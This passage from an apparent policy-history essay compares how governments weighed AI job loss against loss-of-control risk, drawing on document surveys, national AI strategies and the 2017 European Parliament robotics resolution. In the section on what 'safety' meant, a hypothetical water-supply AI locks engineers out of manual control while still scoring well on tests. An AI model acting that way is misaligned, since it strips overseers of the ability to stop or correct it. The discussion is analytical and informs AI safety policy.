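The two explanations are hard to separate because each factor could have caused the other. Safety researchers may have asked for so little because they had no finished remedy for a government to impose, which is a problem of institutional fit. Governments may also have had no responsible body because nobody had campaigned for one. Labour ministries exist partly because workers organised and demanded protection.

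AI ethics had many advocates but fit poorly into existing institutions. No US department was in charge of fairness in algorithms, though academics and campaigners had been raising the subject for years. Officials still discussed it, so institutional fit alone did not determine which dangers they recognized. Of Schiff's 63 documents, 57 discuss ethics in some form and 41 mention fairness or bias. But concrete remedies were much rarer than statements of concern, and officials often defended ethical measures as a way to get the public to adopt AI.

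This suggests that the two explanations apply to different stages. Advocates can get a danger into official documents, but officials are less likely to act on it unless some agency has the tools to do so. If so, AGI was nearly absent from the documents in good part because few people were pressing for action on it. Better institutions would have mattered more once the documents mentioned it. One comparison cannot establish this, particularly since ethics advocates could point to people whom AI had already harmed.

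Britain provides some further evidence that advocates mattered. Prominent researchers at Oxford and Cambridge studied the danger, and the government acknowledged the risk of non-aligned AGI in 2021, although its ministries were not obviously better equipped for the subject than those of other countries. A closer study could compare governments with similar ministries but different numbers of advocates.

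The order of events would help too. If governments created specialist bodies before they began to take loss of control seriously, institutions probably drove the change. If campaigns and warnings came before the bodies, lack of demand looks like the bigger obstacle. The most direct evidence would be internal records from 2016 or 2017 showing that an official proposed work on loss of control and a superior refused because no agency could take it on. Records with no such proposals would favour the view that few people had asked.

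## Three views of what the focus on jobs did to later policy

At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal said was his own biggest nightmare. Altman gave a fairly cheerful answer about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, then said that he didn't think Altman's worst fear was unemployment, and that Altman had never said what it was. Altman replied that he feared the AI industry would cause "significant harm to the world".

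The exchange, which appears in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), can support different views of how the earlier concern with jobs affected policy on catastrophic risk. On the crowding-out view, politicians had heard so much about automation that one of them mistook a warning about extinction for one about unemployment. On the groundwork view, Blumenthal was ready to ask about nightmares because he already believed AI could displace millions of workers, and his question soon brought out the larger fear. Those who think the earlier debate made no difference could quote Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, who said the senators couldn't have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

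### Crowding out

According to the crowding-out view, officials can study only a few dangers properly, and between 2013 and 2022 job loss took up the attention that governments could spare for society-wide dangers from AI. Governments consulted labour economists, who could estimate which occupations were at risk but had no particular reason to study how a machine might escape control. Ministries treated AI as a skills problem, and they had lost several years by the time they wanted a policy on catastrophic risk.

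People often voice this view but seldom defend it at length in print, though parts of the argument appear in works on other subjects. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) is about a split among AI policy researchers between those who worked on present harms and those who worried about more advanced systems. Charlotte Stix coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, so she knew how officials worked on the subject. She and Matthijs Maas warned that AI policy was still flexible but would become rigid as people settled on particular ways of describing the problem. For example, a government that described AI as a skills problem in 2017 might give it to an education ministry, which would ask for a larger training budget rather than a laboratory to test dangerous models.

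Stix and Maas also feared that rival camps would treat policymakers' attention as a "zero-sum good", which one camp could gain only at another's expense. They thought people exaggerated many of the trade-offs, and they did not claim that attention really works this way. But they worried that officials who watched researchers quarrel would start to see them as interest groups. In their view, such a quarrel was part of why nanotechnology researchers missed a chance to influence policy in the early 2000s.

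The most explicit statement of the crowding-out view concerns a later period. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argued in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* in early 2025 that labour politics tends to take over any issue it touches, because voters readily notice job losses and care about them, and politicians have long practice in promising jobs. He points to the press conference for Stargate, a $500 billion AI investment project, where executives promised enormous changes to science but reporters kept asking about employment. However, Leicht was predicting what would happen once AI agents began to replace office workers. Before 2023 the public debate was mostly about forecasts, which voters find easier to ignore than redundancies.

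The Covid-19 pandemic shows that an urgent problem can push slower ones aside. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, cite warnings that governments' focus on the pandemic took attention away from climate change and nuclear proliferation. The pandemic is an imperfect comparison for the focus on jobs, though, because a pandemic occupies a whole government, while a consultation on digital work occupies part of one ministry.

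Most complaints about distraction in the AI debate are instead about talk of extinction, which critics think draws attention away from present harms. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, who called worries about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke this complaint into steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. For each supposed effect of talking about extinction, such as politicians writing laws only for future systems, they asked whether the effect existed, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it took anything away from work on present harms. They found the complaint largely unsupported, partly because one law can deal with both kinds of danger. Risto Uuk worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so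 the researchers had some stake in the result.

Supporters of the crowding-out view have trouble with the same questions. Officials certainly wrote about jobs, but supporters also have to show that this made officials neglect the risk of losing control of AI, and that officials would otherwise have worked on that risk rather than on economic growth or biased algorithms. Experiments on how people divide their attention can test part of this, though most of them study members of the public.

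Britain is a difficult case for the view, because if any concern crowded out catastrophic risks there, it was at least as likely to be bias as jobs. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered both a world without work and superintelligent machines, and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the committee's priorities as matters such as algorithmic bias, privacy and the dominance of a few technology companies. By 2021 the government's regulatory concerns did include disruption to the labour market, along with bias and lack of transparency, while catastrophic risks came in a section at the end of the national strategy.

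The loss may also have been smaller than it sounds. In 2016 the people most worried about losing control of AI asked the White House for little more than research funding. If officials had ignored jobs and listened only to them, they would probably have made more grants and perhaps improved monitoring. Several years of extra research could still have mattered a great deal.

### Groundwork

On the groundwork view, officials who worried about mass unemployment had already accepted that AI could change a whole society. Governments set up AI offices and advisory groups partly to deal with that prospect, and later governments could use them to address other dangers. Ministers also got used to hearing very large claims about AI from respectable people, so a warning about losing control of AI would have sounded less outlandish in 2023 than in 2013.

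Few writers have defended this view at length either, at least as a claim about what happened. Its best support comes from researchers who tried to connect near-term and long-term concerns about AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it was a mistake to see the two as disconnected. They wrote that people worried about the distant future should take an interest in current work, because today's policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes. For instance, a parliamentary committee that had learned to question companies about hiring software might later know what to ask them about a dangerous model.

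In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the usual division between near- and long-term issues confused several things, including how advanced an AI system is and how long its effects last. Job loss shows why it is useful to separate these two. Fairly simple driverless lorries could put drivers out of work, and the towns where the drivers lived might stay poor for decades. An official who studied the problem would be dealing with both existing technology and a long-term effect.

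Stix and Maas named job automation among the effects that would probably become more disruptive as AI improved. Officials who followed automation closely would therefore have had a reason to follow AI's general progress. They also proposed that the camps cooperate through what lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a practical step without agreeing on the reasons. For example, two people could support a rule that laboratories be careful about publishing a powerful model, one because criminals could use it and the other because it might help someone build an uncontrollable successor.

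But they suggested such agreements for research publication, military AI, disinformation, and technologies that let authorities shape what people think, and did not suggest any for jobs.

Job loss is missing from Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument too. They studied *existential risk factors*, conditions that make a catastrophe more likely or harder to handle. In one of their examples, rivalry over AI leads states into an arms race, developers cut corners on safety, and somebody eventually builds AGI without adequate precautions. Their diagram of such routes includes surveillance, corporate lobbying and the carbon emissions from training large models, but not unemployment. Their work supports the idea that present and future dangers are connected, but gives little reason to think that jobs were the connection.

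Jess Whittlestone made that connection about two years after the Senate hearing, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*. The piece starts from Blumenthal's much-mocked remark and draws on a paper about "gradual disempowerment" by Kulveit, Douglas and others. The argument is that if AI did most mental work better than people, employers would need far less human labour. People would then lose much of their influence over the economy, and AI systems would control more of its resources and make more of its decisions. Eventually the economy might serve AI so well that it stopped maintaining things people need to survive. Whittlestone called the assumptions debatable but not unreasonable.

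If the argument is right, Blumenthal's mistake was less foolish than it looked. But Whittlestone's essay is evidence against the groundwork view as an account of what happened. She wrote that she didn't hear many people discussing job loss in this way, and wondered whether those most worried about extreme risks saw jobs as somebody else's subject. Specialists were still neglecting the connection between job loss and loss of control in 2025, so officials in 2016 are unlikely to have come to worry about loss of control through their concern about jobs.

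Concern about job loss could also help policy by mobilising workers. Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that rapid, widespread job losses could unite labour movements behind an international ban on advanced AI. They expect slow displacement to have much less effect, because workers would find other jobs or blame themselves for not keeping up. No such sudden shock happened between 2013 and 2022, so the process they describe would have had little effect in that period.

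Some later evidence also suggests that job loss and catastrophic risk remained separate subjects. An article in Lawfare criticises NIST, the US standards agency, for leaving job loss out of a profile of 12 AI risks that ranged from chemical and biological dangers to data privacy. Officials whose concern about jobs had led them to catastrophic risk would probably have included job loss. When politicians took up AI job losses again in 2025, Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, described political support for "a policy platform that does not yet exist". Years of debate had apparently produced no ready programme even for unemployment. Even so, an official who worked on retraining in 2018 might have learned enough about AI to be useful on a different problem in 2023.

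The earlier debate could even have made large claims about AI less respectable. Officials who had heard the 47 percent estimate in 2013 and then watched employment grow had some reason to distrust the next alarming forecast.

### No effect

The remaining view is that governments changed course in 2023 because of ChatGPT and the campaigning that followed, and would have done so regardless of what they had written about jobs before. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause giant AI experiments. Brookings quotes one of the letter's questions: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI followed two months later.

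British policy fits this account well. In July 2022 the government asked regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns "rather than hypothetical or low risks". By the end of 2023 it had founded an AI Safety Institute and held the Bletchley Park summit. Ritchie and colleagues describe ChatGPT's arrival as "galvanising" concern that the existing approach might not be enough. Swoboda and colleagues think that ChatGPT is the simplest explanation for the surge of investment in AI, and that this investment then increased concern about extinction.

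ChatGPT's release explains the timing of government action better than its content. ChatGPT reached London and Brussels at the same time, yet the EU regulated the development of the most advanced models and Britain did not. Earlier events must have contributed to that difference, but they needn't have involved jobs. Ritchie and colleagues trace Britain's lighter approach partly to Brexit, which allowed the country to depart from European rules and gave its ministers a reason to publicize doing so. All this is consistent with the no-effect view, which is only that the concern with jobs didn't matter.

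Supporters of the groundwork view reply that a government can react quickly to a shock only if it already employs people who understand what has happened. ChatGPT might have triggered the fast response, and officials hired during the years of worry about automation might have made it possible. Checking this requires knowing where the new bodies' staff came from.

### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations about governments that had written a great deal about jobs. If the focus on jobs crowded out catastrophic risk, these governments should have been slow to act on that risk, and their AI units should have been full of labour and skills specialists. If it laid the groundwork, they should have acted early on catastrophic risk and reused some of the people and money from their work on jobs. If it had no effect, a government's record on automation should not help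 predict what it did in 2023.

| Evidence | Crowding out | Groundwork | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Texts with more on jobs have less on loss of control | Later texts on catastrophic risk build on earlier ones about jobs | Loss of control spreads after ChatGPT, with no link to earlier texts on jobs |
| Staff | Labour specialists fill early AI posts, and later bodies hire outsiders | Staff move from automation work to catastrophic-risk bodies | Later bodies hire outsiders |
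| Budgets | Training gets money while officials turn down safety proposals | Later bodies inherit funds or posts | New money arrives after ChatGPT |
| Timing | Governments focused on jobs act late | Governments focused on jobs act early | Timing has no link to the focus on jobs |

Some of this evidence could rule out only one view. If the new bodies recruited almost entirely from universities and AI companies, that would count against the groundwork view, but it is what we would expect under either of the other two. Budgets could distinguish between those two. If a finance ministry refused money for safety research because it had already paid for an automation programme, that would be good evidence for crowding out and against the no-effect view.

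The effects could also have cancelled out. An AI unit in a labour ministry might have ignored the risk of losing control of AI in 2018, then lent experienced staff to a new safety body in 2023. Its government would have lost time early and regained some of it later. Someone looking only at the dates might conclude that the focus on jobs had no effect.

### No government without the automation debate

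Each view compares what governments did with what they would have done if they had worried less about jobs. Nobody can observe what they would have done. The 47 percent estimate spread widely, and researchers cannot rerun events with one country's ministers unaware of it, so they have to compare countries or periods instead.

Suppose two countries have similar AI industries, but one devoted a third of its 2018 AI strategy to job losses while the other barely mentioned them. If the first created a body for catastrophic risk two years after the second, that would support the view that attention to jobs crowded out attention to catastrophic risk. Real countries are rarely so well matched. A government keen on AI tends to write more about every aspect of it, including jobs and loss of control, so attention to both could rise together even if neither influenced the other. Britain's early interest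 in catastrophic risk might owe more to DeepMind and British researchers on extinction risk than to the automation debate.

Comparing periods within one country avoids some of these problems. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) did this in *Setting the AI Agenda*, using opinion articles from leading Swedish newspapers. They found 318 that mentioned AI between 2000 and October 2023 and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics judged whether each article's main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Short-term risks were concrete problems such as unreliable facial recognition, and long-term risks were hypothetical or existential dangers. The academics counted 31 articles on short-term risks and 11 on long-term ones.

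Short-term and long-term risks were both discussed more after ChatGPT, though short-term risks gained more. That is some evidence against the idea that attention is fixed, at least on Swedish opinion pages. But none of the politicians' articles made a long-term risk its main argument, so the change among academics had not yet reached politicians, or at least not their articles. Only five of the 74 articles were mainly about the labour market, which makes Sweden a poor place to test whether concern about jobs crowded out other concerns. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest repeating the study in countries such as Norway, Denmark and Spain.

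A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the earlier jobs debate, because ChatGPT made people think about both unemployment and extinction. A better design would compare the change after November 2022 in countries that had worried a lot about automation with the change in those that hadn't. Governments' influence on one another would still complicate the results. At Bletchley Park, Britain persuaded the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI safety, and a country that joined at Britain's invitation might look like an early mover regardless of its own officials' concerns.

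## Was job loss really the only large risk governments acknowledged?

All three views of how the focus on jobs affected later policy assume that governments had such a focus. Germany's labour ministry certainly did, and so did the White House in December 2016, but they may not have been typical. Since statements by individual ministers can be found to support either answer, a fairer test is to collect a large number of documents and record which topics from a fixed list appear in them. Several groups of researchers have done this.

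### Counting the topics

The most useful count here comes from *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021). They found 224 candidate documents about AI and ethics and kept 112, from 25 countries, that appeared between January 2016 and July 2019. Governments and intergovernmental bodies issued 54 of these, companies 26, and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), including universities, 32.

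Schiff and colleagues worked through over 4,000 pages, scoring each document on 25 topics. A topic scored 0 if it was absent, 1 if it came up only in passing, and 2 if it had its own section or principle or if the document developed it in some other way, for example by explaining why it mattered and what to do about it. Two people scored every document separately, then spent more than 40 hours resolving their differences.

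One of the 25 topics was "artificial general intelligence (AGI) and existential threats", which would have covered loss of control, but it was among the six topics that received the least attention. Most of the documents that discussed it argued that the danger was uncertain or unrealistic and should not be a current priority, much as President Obama's science council had in 2016.

Unemployment scored much higher. Governments put visibly more emphasis on unemployment and economic growth than NGOs did, and the gap between governments and companies was even wider. This is good evidence that job loss was a particular concern of governments compared with other kinds of organisation, but it may not have been the topic they raised most. The five topics with the highest scores overall were social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability, and all three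 sectors treated these as important.

Governments also raised many other topics. The average public-sector document touched on 16.6 of the 25 topics, compared with 15.5 for NGOs and 12 for companies. Many of these topics concern harm to particular people, such as a loan applicant whom a biased program rejects. Few could change a whole society. Misinformation perhaps could, but it was another of the six least-discussed topics. Inequality could too, but Schiff and colleagues found that governments did not give it the extra attention they gave unemployment.

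The researchers thought governments wrote about unemployment as part of a broader concern with the economy. Governments wanted innovation, often to keep up with rival countries, and in many of these documents job loss was a side effect of that innovation. When governments expected innovation to displace workers, they tended to favour "creative destruction", in which new industries grow as old ones die, and to offer education and retraining. They paid less attention to radical changes to the safety net.

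### Smaller and larger reviews

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 prominent guidelines and found the future of employment in 8 of them, while privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17. Four of the 21 came wholly or partly from governments: the White House's October 2016 report, principles from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), guidelines from an EU expert group, and a set of principles backed by China's science ministry. Three of those four discussed employment, compared with 5 of the other 17. This is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with Schiff and colleagues' finding about governments.

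Hagendorff also wrote, mistakenly, that none of the guidelines discussed malevolent AGI or existential threats. The White House report discusses the subject, if only to set it aside. His sample also includes the Asilomar principles, from a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, which call for planning against existential risks, and OpenAI's charter, which is entirely about AGI. He counted a topic only if a guideline discussed it explicitly in at least a paragraph, or mentioned it if the guideline was very short, but these documents meet that standard.

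*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) repeats the claim in its summary of his findings, and also lists technological unemployment among the subjects he thought guidelines neglected. A reader who relied on that summary would conclude that guidelines had overlooked both job loss and loss of control.

Their own review is much larger, with 200 documents from 37 countries, most of them published between 2017 and 2019. They sorted the documents by the kind of problem that motivated each one. About 47 percent dealt mainly with problems of existing AI, such as discrimination by algorithms, 2 percent dealt mainly with future systems, and about 52 percent dealt with both. The mixed group covers labour displacement, autonomous weapons and existential risk alike, so we can't tell from it which of these risks a government was worried about. The few documents mainly about future systems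 are more informative, because they all came from academic and non-profit bodies rather than governments.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, organised 84 documents by ethical principle instead of by danger. They noted that public bodies particularly emphasised AI's effect on the labour market, and cited five documents for this. But solidarity, the principle most closely tied to job loss, appeared in only 6 of the 84. Superintelligence was not one of their categories, so they would have counted any official warning about it under a broader one, such as avoiding harm.

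Officials also read policy papers from outside government. Stanford's AI Index sorted such papers from 2019 and 2020 by topic, covering 42 organisations based in the United States or with a sizeable presence there. These included 27 think tanks, policy institutes and academic bodies, along with civil society groups and companies. Workforce and labour came fourth of 17 topics, behind innovation and technology, international affairs and security, and industry and regulation. Loss of control had no category of its own. An official in Washington who followed these papers would have read plenty about jobs, but probably more about growth and competition with other countries.

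### Six strategies compared

A count can show that a government mentioned a danger, but not what the government said about it. Reading a fixed set of texts, chosen before checking what they contain about risk, helps to show that. The six below include the first national AI strategy and the strategies of the largest AI powers.

Canada's 2017 strategy was a C$125 million research programme, and China's was a plan for the whole economy. In France, Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, published a report for the prime minister in March 2018. The European Commission described the EU's approach a month later, and Germany's cabinet adopted a strategy that November. The Trump administration set out its policy in several texts, including an executive order in February 2019, a research plan that June and guidance for regulators in November 2020.

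| Strategy | Employment | Safety in the ordinary sense | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2017 | Training for AI researchers, with no plan for displaced workers | Not a theme | Not mentioned |
| China, 2017 | Changes in employment structure, and retraining for people who lose work to AI | Safety assessment and "secure and controllable" uses | "Controllable" development, with no account of machines resisting people |
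| France, 2018 | A full part on work, and a proposed public laboratory to study how it changes | Audits of algorithms | Human control over policing software and weapons |
| EU, 2018 | One of three main aims, with help for workers whose jobs change or disappear | Review of product safety and liability rules | Not mentioned |
| Germany, 2018 | A national training strategy and an observatory to follow AI at work | Standards for safe and robust systems | Set aside, because the strategy covers only "weak" AI |
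| United States, 2019–2020 | Training for the jobs of the future | Safe testing, technical standards | In the research plan, but outside the guidance for regulators |

Canada is the clearest exception to the view that governments treated job loss as AI's one large risk. Its government wanted to attract researchers to Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. It also funded work on AI's economic and ethical implications, but did not single out any large danger, either to jobs or to human control.

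China comes closest to the pattern. The State Council puts employment first in its list of possible problems and, near the end of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), tells officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. This is close to the policy under debate, except that the long-term concern is ethics. The council was also fairly optimistic about work, expecting AI to take over repetitive and dangerous tasks and calling for more "high-quality and high comfort jobs". Business leaders were less optimistic, and Caixin Global reported that some were already forecasting staff cuts.

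The German and American governments dealt with loss of control partly by limiting their policies to narrow AI. German officials based their strategy on narrow AI, which they called "weak" AI, and left out "strong" AI. The White House's 2020 guidance likewise excluded general AI. These exclusions show that officials knew about general AI and decided it didn't belong in this kind of policy.

The US research plan of June 2019, by contrast, kept a passage from the 2016 version about long-term safety. The passage raised the possibility that AI systems would one day rewrite their own software, and called for research on keeping such systems aligned with human goals. Seventeen months later, the same administration told regulators that its guidance did not cover such systems. Asking scientists but not regulators to address a danger is reasonable if the danger is remote. It also meant that whether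 a researcher found loss of control in US policy depended on which document they read.

### What "safety" meant

Most of these governments promised safe AI, by which they usually meant something close to reliable AI, which does what its designers intended and does not injure anybody. The promise could be misread as concern about losing control of AI.

An unreliable AI system poses a different risk from one that people can't stop. Suppose a city uses AI to run its water supply. If the system misreads a sensor and the pressure drops, that is a failure of reliability, and engineers can notice it, switch to manual operation and correct the fault. Now suppose the system keeps the pressure perfect, but has learned that manual operation interrupts its work, so it locks the engineers out. It would do very well on a test that measured only water pressure, even though the people in charge could no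 longer stop it.

A more reliable system can be harder to control, because it is more likely to succeed if it tries to stop engineers from changing it. Some methods improve both reliability and control, as safety researchers argued in 2016, but a government can require crash tests for driverless cars without considering what to do about a machine that resists correction.

The reviews of documents blur this difference to varying degrees. Schiff and colleagues were the most careful, because they scored "safety and reliability" separately from AGI and existential threats. Hagendorff put safety together with cybersecurity and found the pair in 15 of his 21 guidelines. The AI Index combined safety, privacy and security in one topic. Jobin and colleagues put safety under "non-maleficence", the duty to avoid harm, which appears in 60 of 84 documents. The harms that the documents described were mainly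 discrimination, violations of privacy and bodily injury, and the researchers do not list loss of control even among the rarer ones.

Translation adds to the confusion. The German *Sicherheit* and the Chinese *anquan* can each mean safety from accidents or security against attack, so "safe" in an English translation may refer to protection from hackers or foreign governments.

The word "control" is hardly a better guide. Hagendorff found human oversight, control or auditing in 12 guidelines and employment in 8. In such texts, these words usually refer to a person's ability to check or overrule a particular decision, for instance when a program denies somebody a benefit. That ability is valuable, and a society that gave it up might gradually lose control of important decisions. But this kind of oversight works only if the system does not resist when someone overrules it.

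China's promise to ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" is the hardest case, because it might express early official concern about runaway machines. However, the phrase closes a paragraph about employment, law, privacy and international relations, and the State Council wanted the *development* of AI to be controllable, presumably by the state. "Secure and controllable" was also already a stock phrase in Chinese cybersecurity policy, where it largely meant technology that foreign suppliers could not tamper with or cut off. The council did want China to be able to assess and control AI security by 2025. That goal could include work on machines that escape human control, but nothing in the wording shows that the council had such machines in mind.

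### Autonomous weapons

Governments did take up one grave danger from AI unrelated to jobs, that of autonomous weapons. Once switched on, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. In November 2012, more than four years before Canada published the first national AI strategy, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on them. It required that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The directive also mentions loss of control, though in the sense of an unauthorised person taking over the weapon.

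Countries began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under a United Nations treaty on conventional arms, and later set up a formal group of experts. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The principles are not binding, but governments spent years negotiating over them, which is more than they did for most of the dangers in their AI strategies.

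Diplomats' work on autonomous weapons seriously weakens the claim that governments saw job loss as AI's one large risk. A war in which machines pick targets faster than people can intervene could kill enormous numbers of people, so the danger is at least as large as unemployment. It is also partly a problem of control, though the diplomats had narrow systems in mind and usually feared that people would choose to delegate too much to them.

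Government discussion of autonomous weapons is easy to miss because it took place in defence and foreign ministries, and national AI strategies often left the subject to them. France's was an exception, since Villani discussed autonomous weapons at some length. Studying only civilian documents also leaves out the part of the US government that bought the most AI. According to the AI Index, the Department of Defense accounted for $1.4 billion of the $1.8 billion that US federal agencies spent on unclassified AI contracts in the 2020 financial year.

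The weapons talks also fit the institutional explanation fairly well, because arms control already had diplomats, treaties and a forum where governments could take the problem.

### Officials who doubted the job losses

Contrary to another assumption in the common account, some officials didn't accept the danger to jobs. The committee that called AI's real risks mundane in 2018 belonged to the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Britain's parliament. In *AI in the UK*, its members wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", and they set aside mass unemployment along with superintelligence. The passage also appears in The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018).

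The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, criticised the committee for leaving out the risk from superintelligent machines. It sarcastically asked what sort of fantasist would fear them, then named Stephen Hawking. It could have made a similar complaint about unemployment, because the committee accepted job loss as an ordinary problem but rejected the idea that job loss would transform society. The committee expected many jobs to disappear and wanted people to retrain. A parliamentary committee does not speak for the government, but its members had spent months taking evidence from people on all sides.

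Steven Mnuchin did speak for a government when, as US Treasury secretary, he dismissed AI job loss as a distant prospect in March 2017. His reasoning was much like that of Obama's officials about General AI. He later explained that he had been thinking of something like R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, and agreed that robotics was already here and that workers needed to prepare. If that is what he meant, he had been dismissing General AI while his listeners thought he was dismissing job loss, so the two dangers were evidently easy to confuse, even for a senior official.

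A few official texts did take both dangers seriously, including the European Parliament's February 2017 resolution on robotics and Britain's 2021 national AI strategy.

### How much of the claim survives

Governments acknowledged other large risks besides job loss. They wrote about privacy, bias and many other harms, negotiated over autonomous weapons, and in a few cases named loss of control as something to prepare for. But in civilian AI policy before 2023, job loss was the society-wide danger they most regularly connected to actual measures, such as training schemes and labour-market research. When they mentioned loss of control, they usually did so to set it aside. Among the six strategies, the US research plans are the main exception.

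The claim that governments saw job loss as a large risk is more doubtful than the claim that they saw it as the only one. Apart from the Obama administration in its last weeks, few governments wrote as though they expected AI to put a big part of the population out of work. They mostly expected jobs to change and some to disappear, at a pace that training could deal with. On that reading, officials were writing about an economic adjustment they thought they could manage, rather than choosing between two catastrophes, and many of them doubted that either catastrophe would happen.

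## The European Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution, which named both risks

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robots and AI. In the first draft, nine months earlier, its author had warned that robots might take over much of human work and that people might lose control of AI. Members then weakened both warnings. Parliament publishes its drafts and the names of members who propose changes, so we can see who weakened the warnings and sometimes why.

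The Parliament cannot propose EU laws, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose one. The Commission may refuse if it gives reasons. For the robotics resolution, the legal affairs committee appointed Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, as rapporteur, the member who writes the request. The recitals in her text, which begin with "whereas", give background, and the numbered paragraphs ask for something. Parliament can therefore mention a danger in the recitals without asking anyone to act on it.

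| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Committee report, January 2017 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpassing people | Possible within a few decades, with a threat to human control and survival | Possible "in the long-term", with no threat described | Unchanged |
| Requests about control | None in the numbered paragraphs | Human control "at all times", and research on long-term risks | Unchanged |
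| Job losses | Robots may take over a large part of human work | The same, and new jobs may not fully replace the lost ones | Warning deleted, monitoring of job trends kept |
| Robot tax | Not proposed | Worth examining | Deleted |
| Basic income | Countries should seriously consider it | Worth debating | Deleted |
| Liability for damage | Strict liability as the rule | Commission to weigh strict liability against an alternative | Unchanged |

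### The first draft

Delvaux (2016), in *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. Without preparation, Delvaux wrote, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps the survival of the species. Less than five months later, President Obama's science council set the same danger aside.

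But Delvaux proposed very little to address the danger she had warned about. She wanted a law covering questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, which was probably too short a period to include that danger, though she also wanted the Commission to update the law once engineers could build robots with much more autonomy. An annex told designers to include kill switches where reasonable, but these might not stop a system that resisted being switched off.

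The rapporteur was willing to mention human extinction in an official text, but most of her proposals addressed unemployment. She proposed that the Commission monitor which occupations were losing work to robots, and that member states seriously consider a general basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. She also wanted companies to disclose how many smart robots they used and how much they saved in social security contributions by using robots instead of staff.

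### Who removed the warning about control

The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (October 2016) lists five changes that members proposed to the recital on loss of control. Three liberals, Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, wanted to delete the recital. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), wanted to keep the idea that AI could surpass human intellect but cut everything about control and survival. Two members of the conservative ECR group proposed smaller changes. Notis Marias added that AI might surpass people "to some degree", and Angel Dzhambazki wrote that the challenge could come "at some future point" if nobody monitored AI closely.

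Delvaux herself made the fifth change, replacing "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective" but keeping the threat to human control. The committee's final wording in effect combined her change with Voss's. In the version that went to the full Parliament, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux (2017) wrote only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term", so a new reader might not realise that the sentence had once been about a danger.

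None of the five amendments came with a written reason. The liberals probably thought the recital was science fiction, since they also tried, without success, to delete the opening reference to Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague. Kallas later told Parliament that thinking about robots in terms of *Star Wars* and *Terminator* was a mistake. Delvaux's motive is less clear. She also proposed deleting her own forecast of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term, so she may have wanted less speculation, whether optimistic or pessimistic.

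The committee also added two requests that Delvaux had not made in May. It said it was essential for humans to have control over intelligent machines "at all times", and it asked for research into the possible long-term risks of AI and robotics. In her draft, she had asked for research programmes with a way to check results in the short term. The committee's written requests about control were therefore stronger, but it no longer explained why control might be at risk. The request for human control may have meant little more than ordinary oversight, because it appears between a call for robots to complement human abilities and a warning about people becoming attached to them. The committee also dropped the request to update the law when robots became much more autonomous.

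### Two views of jobs in one report

Members disagreed more openly about jobs. Eleftherios Synadinos, a Greek member who belonged to no political group, added that robots might take over work "without fully replenishing the lost jobs". He wanted Parliament to consider taxing the work robots did, or charging a fee for each robot, to fund support and retraining for people who lost their jobs. The committee adopted his version almost word for word as recital K, which also covered the strain on pensions and social security and the danger of growing inequality.

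The three liberals had proposed replacing Delvaux's warning with a passage saying that employment grew faster in occupations that used computers more, and that automation could free people from monotonous manual work. The committee added this passage too, directly before recital K. Readers could therefore quote the same page in support of either view of automation.

The committee softened the proposed remedies too. It replaced a call for countries to seriously consider a basic income with a call for an "inclusive debate" about employment, taxes and social security, which might cover basic income. Two of the liberals, Schaake and van Miltenburg, had suggested a European debate on the subject. The committee also removed from the employment paragraphs the idea that companies should report what robots contributed to their results.

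### What the full Parliament cut

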